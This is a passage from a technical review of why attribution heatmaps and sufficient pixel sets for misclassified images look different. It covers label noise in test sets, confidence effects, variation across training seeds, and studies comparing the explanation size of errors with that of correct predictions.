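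Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, used five folds to test how much heatmaps vary between networks. They compared heatmaps of the same image from two networks, only one of which had trained on it. The distance between the heatmaps was 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. They put the distance in one set if both networks classified the image correctly and in another if only one did, and ignored images that both got wrong. Both sets used the same kind of pair, so the difference in whether the networks had trained on the image could not account for a gap between the sets.

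They then measured how well a single threshold could separate the two sets of distances. For each threshold, they took the share of pairs at or below it in which both networks were right, added the share of pairs above it in which one was wrong, and subtracted 1. The score is the highest result over all thresholds, and a score of 1 means perfect separation.

For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.64 with Grad-CAM and 0.52 with RISE, which covers random parts of the image, but only 0.15 with plain gradients and 0.11 with Integrated Gradients. With Grad-CAM, heatmaps of the same image therefore tended to differ more when one of the networks was wrong, while with the gradient methods they differed by similar amounts either way. The networks were only about 78% accurate, so they made far more errors than the network in the ten-class example. If each heatmap explained the class its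 own network predicted, some of the distance between heatmaps may also come from explaining two different classes.

This method compares right and wrong predictions for the same image, so the position of the object cannot explain a difference. Fel and colleagues note that the heatmaps of two different photographs may also look alike even though the network relied on different features.

Training several networks on the same data with different seeds also makes such comparisons possible. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. All the networks can then classify the same test images, which were not used in training. Five networks with 500 errors each provide 2,500 heatmaps. But if all five misclassify the same 300 images and each misclassifies another 200 that the others get right, the heatmaps come from only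 1,300 distinct images, and any statistical test has to allow for the repeats.

An image that all five networks get wrong may have a wrong label or show something that this kind of network consistently misclassifies, while an image that only one network gets wrong is more likely to be borderline. Pooling the seeds includes five heatmaps for each of the 300 images that all five get wrong and only one for each of the others, so the average mostly describes errors that do not depend on the seed.

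The cleanest way to get more errors is to run the original network on new test images, collected and labelled in the same way as the original ones. This takes a lot of labelling, because at 95% accuracy someone has to label an average of 20 images to find one error. Labelling only the images on which the network has low confidence would take less work, but would leave out its confident errors. A test set from another source may contain different kinds of images. If accuracy falls to 90% on it, the error rate doubles, and the extra errors may have causes that are rare in the original test set.

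Corrupting the images or swapping their backgrounds easily produces many errors, but these may have different causes from the errors on the original images. In the example with blurred images, at least 2,500 of the 3,000 errors are on images that the network classified correctly without the blur.

### Wrong labels among the errors

More errors from the same source reduce sampling noise, but not the share of wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how common wrong labels are in ten datasets. They first looked for suspicious labels using predictions from networks that had not trained on the images being checked. An algorithm estimated how often images of one class carry the label of another, and from that how many labels were wrong. It then flagged that many images, starting with those where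 the network's probability for the recorded label fell furthest below its probability for another class.

Five paid workers looked at each flagged image and said whether they saw the recorded label, the label the algorithm suggested, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the recorded label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. They confirmed errors in 54 of the 275 flagged images in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 0.54% of all 10,000 images. In the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, they confirmed errors in 2,916 of 5,440 flagged images, or 5.83% of all 50,000. Both figures are lower bounds, because the workers did not check images the algorithm had not flagged.

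The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, as in the ten-class example. If the classifier's prediction differs from the recorded label on all 54 mislabeled images, they make up 10.8% of its 500 errors. At the ImageNet rate, 583 of the 10,000 labels would be wrong, more than enough to account for all 500 errors. The true share is probably lower in both cases, because a network sometimes predicts the recorded wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks do this more often than smaller ones.

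It is also too strong to call some of these labels wrong. A majority of workers agreed on the suggested alternative for only 18 of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, and those 18 make up 3.6% of the 500 errors. For another 32, no answer had a majority, so many of these images are probably ambiguous.

The share of errors with doubtful labels increases as networks improve. A classifier with 99% accuracy on the same test set makes only 100 errors, and the 54 doubtful images could be more than half of them. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) shows a similar trend on ImageNet. Five paid viewers looked at each validation image that a network had misclassified and said whether the predicted class was relevant to the image. The table shows how the error rate changes when predictions accepted by at least four of the five viewers count as correct.

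| Network | Original error rate | Error rate after viewers' answers | Share of errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.39% | 17.93% | 43% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.53% | 14.37% | 44% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.85% | 10.87% | 52% |
| ResNet-101 | 22.69% | 9.47% | 58% |

All five viewers accepted the prediction for 39.76% of ResNet-101's errors. Some of the recorded labels in these cases may still be correct, because the viewers did not have to choose between the two classes and many ImageNet pictures fit more than one. For example, "wing" is a reasonable answer for a picture labelled "airliner".

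These percentages probably do not apply to CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap much less. The workers in the study by Northcutt and colleagues found both labels present in 597 of the ImageNet images but in none of the CIFAR-10 images.

In the same study, Stock and Cisse made tiny changes to pictures from 20 ImageNet classes to mislead ResNet-101, which raised its error rate to 92.04%. Counting predictions as correct if at least four viewers accepted them lowered the rate only to 76.78%, so the viewers had accepted about 17% of these errors, compared with 58% of the network's ordinary ones. The two sets of images cover different classes, but the gap suggests that errors on deliberately manipulated images are a poor substitute for ordinary errors.

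Images that count as errors only because their labels are wrong should make the heatmaps of errors look more like those of correct predictions. If a picture of a dog is labeled "cat" and the network correctly predicts dog, its heatmap for "dog" should look like that of any other dog. In a group of 50 dog predictions counted as wrong, about five such images would add a faint version of the usual dog pattern to the average heatmap. Ambiguous pictures are more likely to contribute to the lack of structure, because the network may have low confidence in its predictions for them.

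*Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021) gives varied examples of errors by a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. In some, the network confuses the labelled object with another object in the picture, misreads features of the object itself or relies on the background. In one other, the label is doubtful and the network's answer fits the picture better.

Fel found a similar mixture in photographs of French railway signals. He applied seven attribution methods to errors made by a ResNet-50 with an accuracy above 90%. He writes that the human eye tends to agree with the network on these examples. Some of the labels were wrong. Many others were right, but odd lighting or camera problems had obscured the signal's true colour. He gives no count, and he relied on his own judgement rather than a panel of viewers.

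It is unclear what should count as a mistake in these cases. If a violet signal looks red in the photograph, a network's output of "red" is correct for the picture but wrong for the signal itself. The label is already right, so changing it would not help.

Fel also found puzzling heatmaps for white signals that the network classified correctly. The scores often fell away from the lights, in places that varied from picture to picture. If white signals were common among the errors, that alone would make the errors look less structured, unless the analyst matched the mix of classes in the errors and the correct predictions.

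In the ten-class example, having five people check all 500 errors would take 2,500 judgements. The same people should also check a matched subsample of 500 predictions scored as correct, because some of those match a wrong label. They should do this without knowing which images the network got wrong.

### Test images with few training counterparts

Some test images may have weak heatmaps because the training set contains few pictures like them. Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025), in *Unpacking “Baby”*, introduced a method called XICH (XAI-based Intra-Class Hierarchies, where XAI stands for explainable AI) to investigate this. They applied it to ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It works as follows:

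1. Take the evaluation images of one class and sort them into clusters, five per class in the CIFAR-100 experiments, according to the features that the network computes just before its final layer.
2. Choose two clusters and arrange images from both in a two-by-two mosaic.
3. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap of the whole mosaic for the class that the images share, and record what share of the total score falls on the images from each cluster.
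4. Average this share over 25 mosaics. A cluster with more than half of the score is dominant over the other.
5. Assign each training image of the class to one of the clusters and count how many each cluster receives.

In the CIFAR-100 class "baby", front views dominated side views, which in turn dominated pictures of babies lying further away in a bed. The least dominant clusters in a class generally had few training images. Santos and colleagues conclude that the network gives weaker heatmaps to kinds of image it rarely saw in training. But among the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, there was almost no dominance between clusters, even though one cluster contained only three images. The most dominant clusters also did not always have the most training images.

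This could explain weak heatmaps among errors if the network misclassifies unfamiliar images more often. But Santos and colleagues did not separate correct from wrong predictions, so their results do not show that errors are more common in the clusters with few training images. Dominance is also relative, so a picture that receives little of the score in a mosaic may have a clear, compact heatmap when the network processes it alone.

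A low number of training images in a cluster is also hard to interpret without the number of evaluation images in that cluster. If babies in beds are rare in both sets, the training set represents them fairly.

An analyst could test the connection by counting the errors in each cluster and comparing the cluster's share of the test images with its share of the training images. Suppose one cluster contains 10% of the cat images in the test set but only 2% of those in the training set, and the network misclassifies 20% of the cluster's test images compared with 5% of all cat images in the test set. Errors would then come disproportionately from a kind of cat that was rare in the training set. Collecting more test images would produce more of the same errors, whereas adding images of such cats to the training set would probably prevent many of them.

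## How do low confidence and the class being explained change the heatmap?

A classifier is usually less confident in its wrong predictions than in its correct ones. When a prediction is wrong, the analyst also has to choose whether to explain the predicted class or the labelled class. Low confidence and the choice of class can both make a heatmap look scattered, even if the network relied on the same parts of the image as it does when it is right.

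### Weak scores and visible noise

Some attribution methods divide a fixed total among the pixels. In layer-wise relevance propagation, as Sarpong and Commey set out, the pixel scores Rᵢ add up to the logit z_c of the explained class c:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = z_c

In Integrated Gradients, the relevance values sum to the explained class's logit minus its logit for the reference image, so a low logit leaves less relevance to distribute. Suppose the reference logit is 0 and the animal covers ten cells of a 14 by 14 heatmap. In a clear photograph the logit is 5, and each of the ten cells receives 0.5. In a poor photograph the logit is 1.5, and each receives 0.15. In both, the other 186 cells contain noise, half at +0.1 and half at −0.1, which cancels out in the total.

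Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so that the brightest cell has a value of 1. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) describes this normalisation as a standard step for Grad-CAM and related methods. After rescaling, the noise is 20% as strong as the peak in the first heatmap (0.1/0.5) and 67% as strong in the second (0.1/0.15). The animal stands out in the first heatmap, while the second looks scattered, although the network relied on the same ten cells in both. Measures of concentration also change, because they use shares of the total. The animal's cells make up 5% of the grid and account for 21% of the total absolute score in the first heatmap, but only 7% in the second.

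This calculation assumes that the noise stays the same when the signal weakens. If both shrank in proportion, rescaling would restore the original heatmap. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, computed gradients for 145 classes on 1,000 random ImageNet images and found that gradients tended to be larger for higher logits. But the size of a gradient includes both signal and noise, so we can't infer from this whether their ratio changes. Before rescaling, an analyst can check the ratio by comparing the scores on the object with the variation elsewhere in the image.

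Low confidence also does not always mean a low logit. In the earlier example, a network with logits of 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes had a confidence of 70%. If the dog logit were 0, the confidence would be 94%, but the values in the heatmap for "cat" would sum to 5 in both cases. An error caused by a strong competing class therefore need not have a weak heatmap.

Integrated Gradients heatmaps also depend on the reference image. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If both features are 0 in the reference, each scores 1/2. If the first is 1 in the reference and the second is 0, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. In photographs, a black pixel always scores 0 against a black reference, because the method multiplies by the difference between them. If a network's errors include many black cats or night-time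 pictures, their heatmaps may leave out much of the object for this reason alone.

### Explaining a probability instead of a logit

Some analysts explain the softmax probability p_c of a class instead of its logit. This probability rises at a rate of p_c(1 − p_c) with the class's own logit and falls at a rate of p_c p_k with the logit of any other class k. Its gradient is therefore

∇p_c = p_c(∇z_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ)

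where the sum runs over all the classes, including c. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as

∇p_c = p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k(∇z_c − ∇z_k)

The second form shows that the heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the logit heatmaps. Cai proves the same for Grad-CAM, as long as the map keeps its negative values.

If the model assigns 70% to cat and 26% to dog, the gradient of the cat probability is about 0.21 times the gradient of the cat logit, minus 0.18 times that of the dog logit, minus very small multiples of the other logits' gradients. A patch of fur that raises the cat and dog logits equally almost disappears from the heatmap. An ear that raises only the cat logit has a positive score, and a muzzle that raises only the dog logit has a negative one. Two or three close competing classes can each add patches, and a measure such as entropy includes all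 of these patches because it is computed from absolute scores. The heatmap then looks fragmented because it combines evidence for several classes, even with no distinct error mechanism.

The effect depends on both how much probability remains and how the competing classes share it. If the network gives cat 99% and dog most of the rest, the rescaled heatmap still mainly contrasts cat with dog. If the rest is spread over hundreds of classes, their gradients partly cancel, and the heatmap resembles the one for the cat logit. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the gradient of a dominant class is also about three to four times as large as the others, which makes the competing classes less visible.

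Eriksson and colleagues compared logit heatmaps with probability heatmaps on a VGG-16 network that recognises 200 species of bird, using pictures in which the second most probable species had a probability above 10%. The logit heatmaps for the top two species differed mostly in intensity, while the probability heatmaps were almost complementary. They then blurred everything except the regions with positive Grad-CAM scores for the second species. That species' share of the top two probabilities rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with the logit heatmaps and to 0.76 with the probability heatmaps. They note that the probability heatmaps have an obvious advantage in this test, since they explain the quantity it measures. For pictures in which the second species was below 10%, the two kinds of heatmap gave almost identical results for the top species' positive regions.

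At very high confidence, the heatmap for a probability can fail. In Cai's example, a ResNet-18 network recognised an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM marked the animal when it explained the logit but not when it explained the probability, because the probability's gradient was close to zero. The poor heatmaps here belong to confident predictions, most of which are correct. Cai instead explains the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability, which preserves the logit heatmap when the logarithm's gradient approaches zero.

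### A tiger shark predicted as a hammerhead

Cai also shows a Grad-CAM heatmap for a picture of a tiger shark that ResNet-18 classified as a hammerhead. The heatmap for "hammerhead" highlights the tail, while the heatmaps for a tiger shark and a hammerhead that were each classified correctly cover the whole body. Cai suggests that a user may infer that the network made the error because the tail resembles a hammerhead's. This is plausible, but Cai's combined score subtracts some of the evidence for other classes, which may have removed the body from the heatmap. Covering the tail and rerunning the network would test the user's inference more directly.

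The table below gives hypothetical scores for such an error, using a method whose scores add up to the logit.

| Part of the shark | Score for hammerhead (prediction) | Score for tiger shark (label) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Body | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Tail | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |

The heatmap for the prediction shows what raised the hammerhead score, mainly the body and the tail. The heatmap for the label shows the evidence the network found for the right answer, mainly the body and the head. Only the difference between the two heatmaps shows why the network predicted hammerhead. The body counted equally towards both classes, and the tail outweighed the head. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar distinction and classes ordinary Grad-CAM as an answer to "Why P?", where P is the predicted class.

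The choice of class matters when an analyst compares errors with correct predictions. If the analyst explains the labelled class for every image, the heatmaps of correct predictions explain the class with the highest logit, while those of errors explain a class with a lower logit and so have less score to distribute by construction. Cai argues that using the label mixes the network's accuracy into the evaluation of its explanations, and therefore explains the predicted class, which is also available when the correct class is unknown.

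A difference heatmap sums to the gap between two logits, which is small for a narrow error, but it contains the noise of both heatmaps. If each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Correct predictions also have no wrongly predicted class to subtract. For both errors and correct predictions, one can instead subtract the heatmap of the class with the second-highest logit from that of the predicted class, which at least treats both groups in the same way.

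### Methods that barely respond to the class

With some methods, the choice of class makes little difference to the heatmap. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested Grad-CAM and four related methods on correctly classified images from a random sample of 1,000 per network and dataset. For each image, they computed heatmaps for the two most probable classes and measured the overlap between their top 5% of pixels. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%, which is a lenient threshold because two unrelated heatmaps would share only about 5% of these pixels.

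On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed with a DenseNet-201 network but failed with ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large. But when Williamson and colleagues used DenseNet's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM also failed there, as did three of the other four methods.

An accurate method can produce heatmaps that overlap heavily. In the table above, the shark's body counts equally towards both classes, so both heatmaps should highlight it. Williamson and colleagues' own method, also called CASE, removes the part of a class's gradient shared with the three classes the network most often confuses it with. It passed with all four networks. But masking the top 5% of pixels in its heatmaps lowered ResNet-50's confidence by an average of 0.141, compared with 0.136 for Grad-CAM, and the difference was not significant. With VGG-19, masking the pixels chosen by two of the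 standard methods lowered confidence significantly more than masking those chosen by CASE.

If an explanation method largely ignores the class being explained, its heatmap for a wrong prediction will resemble its heatmap for the correct class. The heatmaps of errors will then look like those of correct predictions, even if the network relied on something unusual. This can explain why a study finds no difference between the two groups, but not why the heatmaps of errors look less structured.

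Misclassified images can still differ from correctly classified ones. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, tests how far heatmaps depend on what a network has learned by replacing its trained weights with random ones. One of its methods, SmoothGrad, averages the heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. On 40 images of apple crops, SmoothGrad heatmaps made after randomising the final classifier had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. Much of a SmoothGrad heatmap therefore reflects basic image features, such as edges. If the misclassified images include more blurred or cluttered ones, their SmoothGrad heatmaps may look less orderly regardless of what the network relied on.

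### How much heatmaps change when a network is retrained

Retraining a network with a different seed can change its heatmaps considerably, even if its accuracy stays about the same. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured this effect in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (CVPR 2023). In one experiment, they trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, starting each from different random weights. The networks' accuracy ranged only from 87.4% to 89.1%.

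For each image, Woerl and colleagues averaged the 30 heatmaps pixel by pixel to get a mean μ, and computed each pixel's standard deviation σ across the networks. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. The table gives average ratios for ResNet18. SHAP, one of the methods in the table, scores features by their average effect when added to different subsets of the other features.

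| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |

A ratio of 0.59 means the noise is 70% larger than the signal. If the noise is independent across networks, two networks' heatmaps for the same image have a cosine similarity of only about 0.26, where 1 means identical apart from brightness. Even the lowest ratios include some chance agreement, because averaging pure noise over 30 networks still gives a ratio of 0.18.

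Grad-CAM was the only method with ratios above 1, but this comparison may overstate its advantage. Standard Grad-CAM discards negative values, and the average brightness that remains counts as signal. Random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.73 even though they share no pattern. However, Woerl and colleagues found a similar ranking of the methods on four images using a separate measure of structural similarity.

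Most of the variation remained when Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights and varied only the other random choices in training, with the ratio for ResNet18 rising from 0.69 to 0.83. Averaging over 30 networks improves the ratio by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, but the averaged result describes what the networks have in common and doesn't explain why one of them made a particular error.

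Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and the quality of the network's softmax predictions on Imagenette. This is evidence against the idea that low confidence generally makes gradient heatmaps noisier. But the ratio measures variation between networks, and a single network's heatmap can also contain noise that every retrained copy would share.

Woerl and colleagues attribute part of this variation to networks focusing on different features of the same class, so not all of it should be treated as a fault of the heatmaps. If one network recognises a dog by its ears and another by its legs, their heatmaps should differ. An error mechanism found in one network may therefore be real even if another network lacks it.

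In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each setting, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They compared heatmaps only where two networks predicted the same class, so the differences could not come from explaining different classes. On data in tables, varying the starting weights generally led to the least agreement about the most important features. The source of randomness mattered less on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

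Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) found more stable heatmaps in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, but they retrained only the last few layers on top of a fixed, pretrained network. Their networks predicted how authentic AI-generated images would seem to people. Heatmaps were typically similar across ten retrained versions of the same type of network, while agreement between different types was generally weak. The stability is not very surprising for Grad-CAM, because it draws on features that were the same in all ten versions.

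*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select important features in biological data from corals. When only the random seed changed, the selected features overlapped no more than randomly chosen ones would. With so little training data, the starting weights influenced the ranking more than the data did.

Summaries over many images can be stable even when individual heatmaps are not. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) scores image regions instead of single pixels and correlates the scores of different networks. These correlations changed little when the networks were retrained with other seeds. For a small set of errors, comparing regions such as object and background may therefore be better than comparing individual pixels.

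### When low confidence is part of the error

Low confidence can result from the same mechanism as the error. This is a problem for an analyst who wants to remove the effect of confidence, for instance by comparing errors only with correct predictions of similar confidence. Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for the other eight classes, so the network predicts cat with 91% confidence. If the cat is on a lead, and the lead adds 3.3 to the dog logit, it both changes the prediction to dog and lowers the confidence to 56%.

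If the analyst excludes all predictions below 60% confidence, the sample loses this error and the evidence of how it arose. Comparing the error with correct predictions at 56% confidence keeps it in the sample, but some of the correctly classified images may also contain conflicting cues, such as a dog on a sofa when the training images of sofas mostly show cats. The heatmaps for errors and correct predictions might then look equally fragmented, although the network relied on misleading objects in both groups.

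A blurred photograph of a cat could also be classified as a dog at 56%, because the blur weakened the evidence for every class. Covering the lead in the first picture should restore the confident prediction of cat, but covering any one small region of the blurred picture would not.

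## Do wrong predictions rest on different parts of the image?

Studies that compare correct and wrong predictions usually find some difference in what the network relied on, but the direction of the difference varies. On ImageNet, networks needed more of the image to make a wrong prediction than a correct one, while on CIFAR-10 they needed less. There is also some evidence that wrong predictions rely more on the background. None of these studies matched wrong and correct predictions for both confidence and class, so differences in confidence or class may explain part of each result.

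### How to find a sufficient pixel set

An attribution heatmap scores every pixel but does not show how many pixels the network needs for its prediction. A sufficient pixel set does show this, because it is a small set of pixels from which the network still makes the same prediction after an analyst masks all the others. Its size is a single number for each image, so a small sample of misclassified images makes the average size noisy but does not bias it.

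Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found such sets with a program called ReX. It needs no access to the inside of the network and works as follows:

1. Divide the image into four regions and mask them in every combination, by setting their pixels to 0 after the usual preprocessing.
2. Note which combinations of visible regions still lead to the original prediction, and give those regions a share of the responsibility for it.
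3. Divide these regions into smaller ones and test them in the same way.
4. Repeat the whole process from new random divisions, 20 times by default, and combine the results into a map of each pixel's responsibility.
5. Start from a fully masked image and restore pixels in order of responsibility until the network predicts the original class again.

The restored pixels only have to make the original class score higher than every other class, so the network's confidence in that class may be very low.

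*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* instead requires the probability of the predicted class to reach a fixed threshold, such as 99%. On CIFAR-10, its search starts from the complete image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, until every pixel is masked. It then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so testing every remaining pixel at every step takes about 525,000 runs of the network.

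Neither search is certain to find the smallest sufficient set. One image can have several sufficient sets in different places, and the search method affects which one is found. When *Overinterpretation* kept the top 5% of pixels for a ResNet20 network, they were concentrated along the bottom edge of the images. Breaking ties randomly moved the concentration to the centre, so the original pattern probably arose because the search broke ties between equally unimportant pixels in a fixed order. With a faster search based on gradients, the pixels were concentrated at the edges again. The location of a sufficient set is therefore weak evidence of what the network relied on. Comparing the sizes of sets is probably safer, although a different search may change those too.

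An image can also have a small sufficient set without a compact heatmap, so the size of these sets measures something different from the entropy or area of a heatmap. On ImageNet, *Overinterpretation* found that the gradient-based search often removed the pixels with the highest saliency early.

### More pixels on ImageNet, fewer on CIFAR-10

Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on 15 networks of five types. They had labels for 500 randomly chosen ImageNet images, so they could compare correct and wrong predictions only on those. The table shows the average set size, as a share of the image, for five of the networks.

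| Network | Correct predictions | Errors | Number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 Large | 7.5% | 12.2% | 60 |
| EVA Giant | 5.2% | 6.5% | 53 |
| ViT Huge V2 | 10.2% | 11.3% | 64 |
| ResNet152-B A2 | 13.6% | 18.7% | 79 |
| Inception V3 | 23.1% | 27.1% | 100 |

The sets were larger for errors than for correct predictions in all 15 networks, by between 1.1 and 5.1 percentage points. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between the networks, the increase was 2.6 points (standard error 0.4). Kelly and colleagues describe this effect as small. The differences between networks are much larger. Inception V3 needed almost twice as much of the image for its correct predictions as ConvNext-V2 Large did for its errors.

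If the networks were independent and errors were no different from correct predictions, the chance that all 15 would show larger sets for errors would be about 1 in 33,000. But they all classified the same 500 images and probably got many of the same ones wrong. If these images are cluttered or show the object at an odd angle, every network may need more pixels for them, whether or not its prediction is right. The 15 results would then be closer to a single result than to 15 independent ones.

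Comparing networks that classify the same image differently would avoid this problem. Kelly and colleagues show one such case, a picture that ImageNet labels "home theater". EVA predicted that label, while two ConvNext networks predicted "television". The sufficient sets of EVA and one of the ConvNext networks were similar in size and position, so these two networks relied on much the same part of the picture but classified it differently. One picture is not enough to tell how common this is, and the two classes overlap so much that the label itself is debatable.

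They also repeated the analysis on 50 images from another dataset, Caltech-256, and found an increase of 3.3 points. This adds little evidence, because the accuracies they report imply only 37 errors across all 15 networks, and some networks made none. They give a standard error of 0.01%, which is far too small for 37 errors, since about 1,000 errors on ImageNet gave a standard error of 0.4%. It may be a misprint for 1%.

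Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels are another complication. At the rate Northcutt and colleagues found in the ImageNet validation set, about 29 of the 500 labels would be wrong, which would probably hide part of the gap. Suppose 20 of ConvNext-V2 Large's 60 errors were actually correct predictions with sets of the usual size, 7.5%. The other 40 would then have to average about 14.6% for the overall average to be 12.2%. Ambiguous pictures could instead exaggerate the gap if networks need more pixels to classify them.

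The mix of classes could widen the gap. For an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, *Overinterpretation* found sets that averaged 40% of the image for English foxhounds and 27% for whippets, but only 1.4% for wallets and 1.1% for bearskins. Dog breeds are also easy to confuse. Suppose a network needs 27% of the image for any dog and 7% for anything else, whether or not it is right. If dogs make up 10% of its correct predictions and 25% of its errors, the average is 9% for correct predictions and 12% for errors. This three-point gap is larger than the one Kelly and colleagues found, and it comes entirely from the mix of classes. With 500 images spread over 1,000 classes, they could not have compared errors and correct predictions within each class.

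*Overinterpretation* reports the opposite result for three networks with accuracies of 93% to 95% on CIFAR-10. At a threshold of 99%, their sufficient sets averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. The sets for correct predictions were significantly larger than those for errors at every threshold in the study, both on the ordinary test images and on a random sample of 2,000 images from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur and other damage.

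The paper concludes that errors often rest on smaller and more spurious sets of pixels. The evidence that the sets are smaller is good, but the evidence that they are more spurious is indirect. Four volunteers tried to classify pictures with only some of the pixels visible. Their accuracy was about 19% with 5% of the pixels, 40% with 30% and 68% with half, so larger sets do contain more that people can recognise. However, the networks had classified all of these pictures correctly and with high confidence. The sufficient sets are also only about half the size of the smallest sets the volunteers saw, so people would probably fail to recognise the ones for correct predictions as well.

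Small sets do not consistently indicate a poor network either. On CIFAR-10, combining networks into an ensemble raised both accuracy and set size. In Kelly and colleagues' sample, however, the ConvNext and EVA networks were about 89% accurate and needed 5% to 8% of the image, while the Inception networks were at most 84% accurate and needed over 20%.

### Can the size of an explanation reveal an error?

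If errors have unusually large or small explanations, the size could serve as a warning when the correct label is unknown. Kelly and colleagues suggest such a check, and *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests one. Each explanation in that paper is a set of pixels. If those pixels stay fixed, provably no combination of small changes to the other pixels can alter the predicted class. A small change means up to 5% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and up to 1% for GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs.

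Their program, VeriX+, first ranks the pixels by how much a small change to each could lower the score of the predicted class, from least to most. It then checks them in that order, often in batches to save time. At each step, a verification tool tries to prove that changes to these pixels, together with all those already discarded, cannot alter the prediction. If the proof succeeds, the program discards the pixels as irrelevant. Any pixel for which the proof fails stays in the explanation.

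For a small network with 94% accuracy on MNIST, the explanations averaged 177 of the 784 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for errors, with 300 images in each sample. The difference is much larger than on ImageNet, but much of it may follow from how the explanations are defined. When the two highest logits are close, small changes to a few pixels can reverse their order, so the explanation has to hold most of the image fixed.

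Suppose a small change to any pixel can narrow the gap between the two highest logits by 0.01, and the changes add up. If the gap is 6, the program can discard about 600 of the 784 pixels, which leaves 184 in the explanation. If the gap is 3.8, it can discard only about 380, which leaves 404. These sizes are close to the averages that Wu and colleagues found, even though every pixel in the example is equally important and the network relies on the same evidence in both cases. Real networks are more complicated, but a small gap can produce a large explanation by itself.

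Wu and colleagues also made tiny changes to MNIST images to mislead the network. When the network still classified a manipulated image correctly, the explanation averaged 466 pixels, compared with 399 when it misclassified an ordinary image. An explanation's size therefore seems to reflect how easily the prediction could change at least as much as whether it is wrong.

A second network, trained on a mixture of ordinary and manipulated images to make it more robust, had explanations averaging 128 pixels for correct predictions and 311 for errors. These averages exclude images for which no small change could alter the prediction, which were 52% of the correct predictions but only 2% of the errors. Counting these images as having explanations of size zero lowers the averages to about 61 and 305 pixels, so excluding them understates the gap.

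To test whether explanation size can reveal errors, Wu and colleagues collected 500 correct predictions and 500 errors from each dataset. They first ranked the images by explanation size alone and by confidence alone. Such rankings are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random error ranks above a random correct prediction, where 50% is chance. They describe size as competitive with confidence on both datasets. They also report AUROCs of 93% and 98% for one network, but those are for a different task, in which the network had learned only digits and explanation size was used to tell whether an image was a digit.

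They then used 700 of the images to train a simple classifier on both size and confidence, and tested it on the other 300. It distinguished errors from correct predictions with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures do not show how much size helps beyond confidence alone, because the classifier used both.

Using equal numbers of errors and correct predictions also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. In the ten-class example, which has 500 errors and 9,500 correct predictions, a detector that classified 82% of each group correctly would flag 410 errors and 1,710 correct predictions. Only 19% of the flagged images would be errors.

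### What could explain the conflict over size

The three studies differ in much more than their datasets.

| | ImageNet (ReX) | CIFAR-10 | Digits and traffic signs (VeriX+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size for errors | Larger | Smaller | Larger |
| What the pixels must do | Keep the predicted class on top | Keep its probability above a threshold | Guarantee the class against small changes elsewhere |
| Treatment of the other pixels | Set to 0 after preprocessing | Set to the average over all images | Varied by up to 5% or 1% |
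| Errors included | All | Those with a confidence above the threshold | Samples of 300 to 500 |
| Equal numbers of errors and correct predictions | No | No | Yes |
| Matched for confidence | No | Only by a shared minimum | No |
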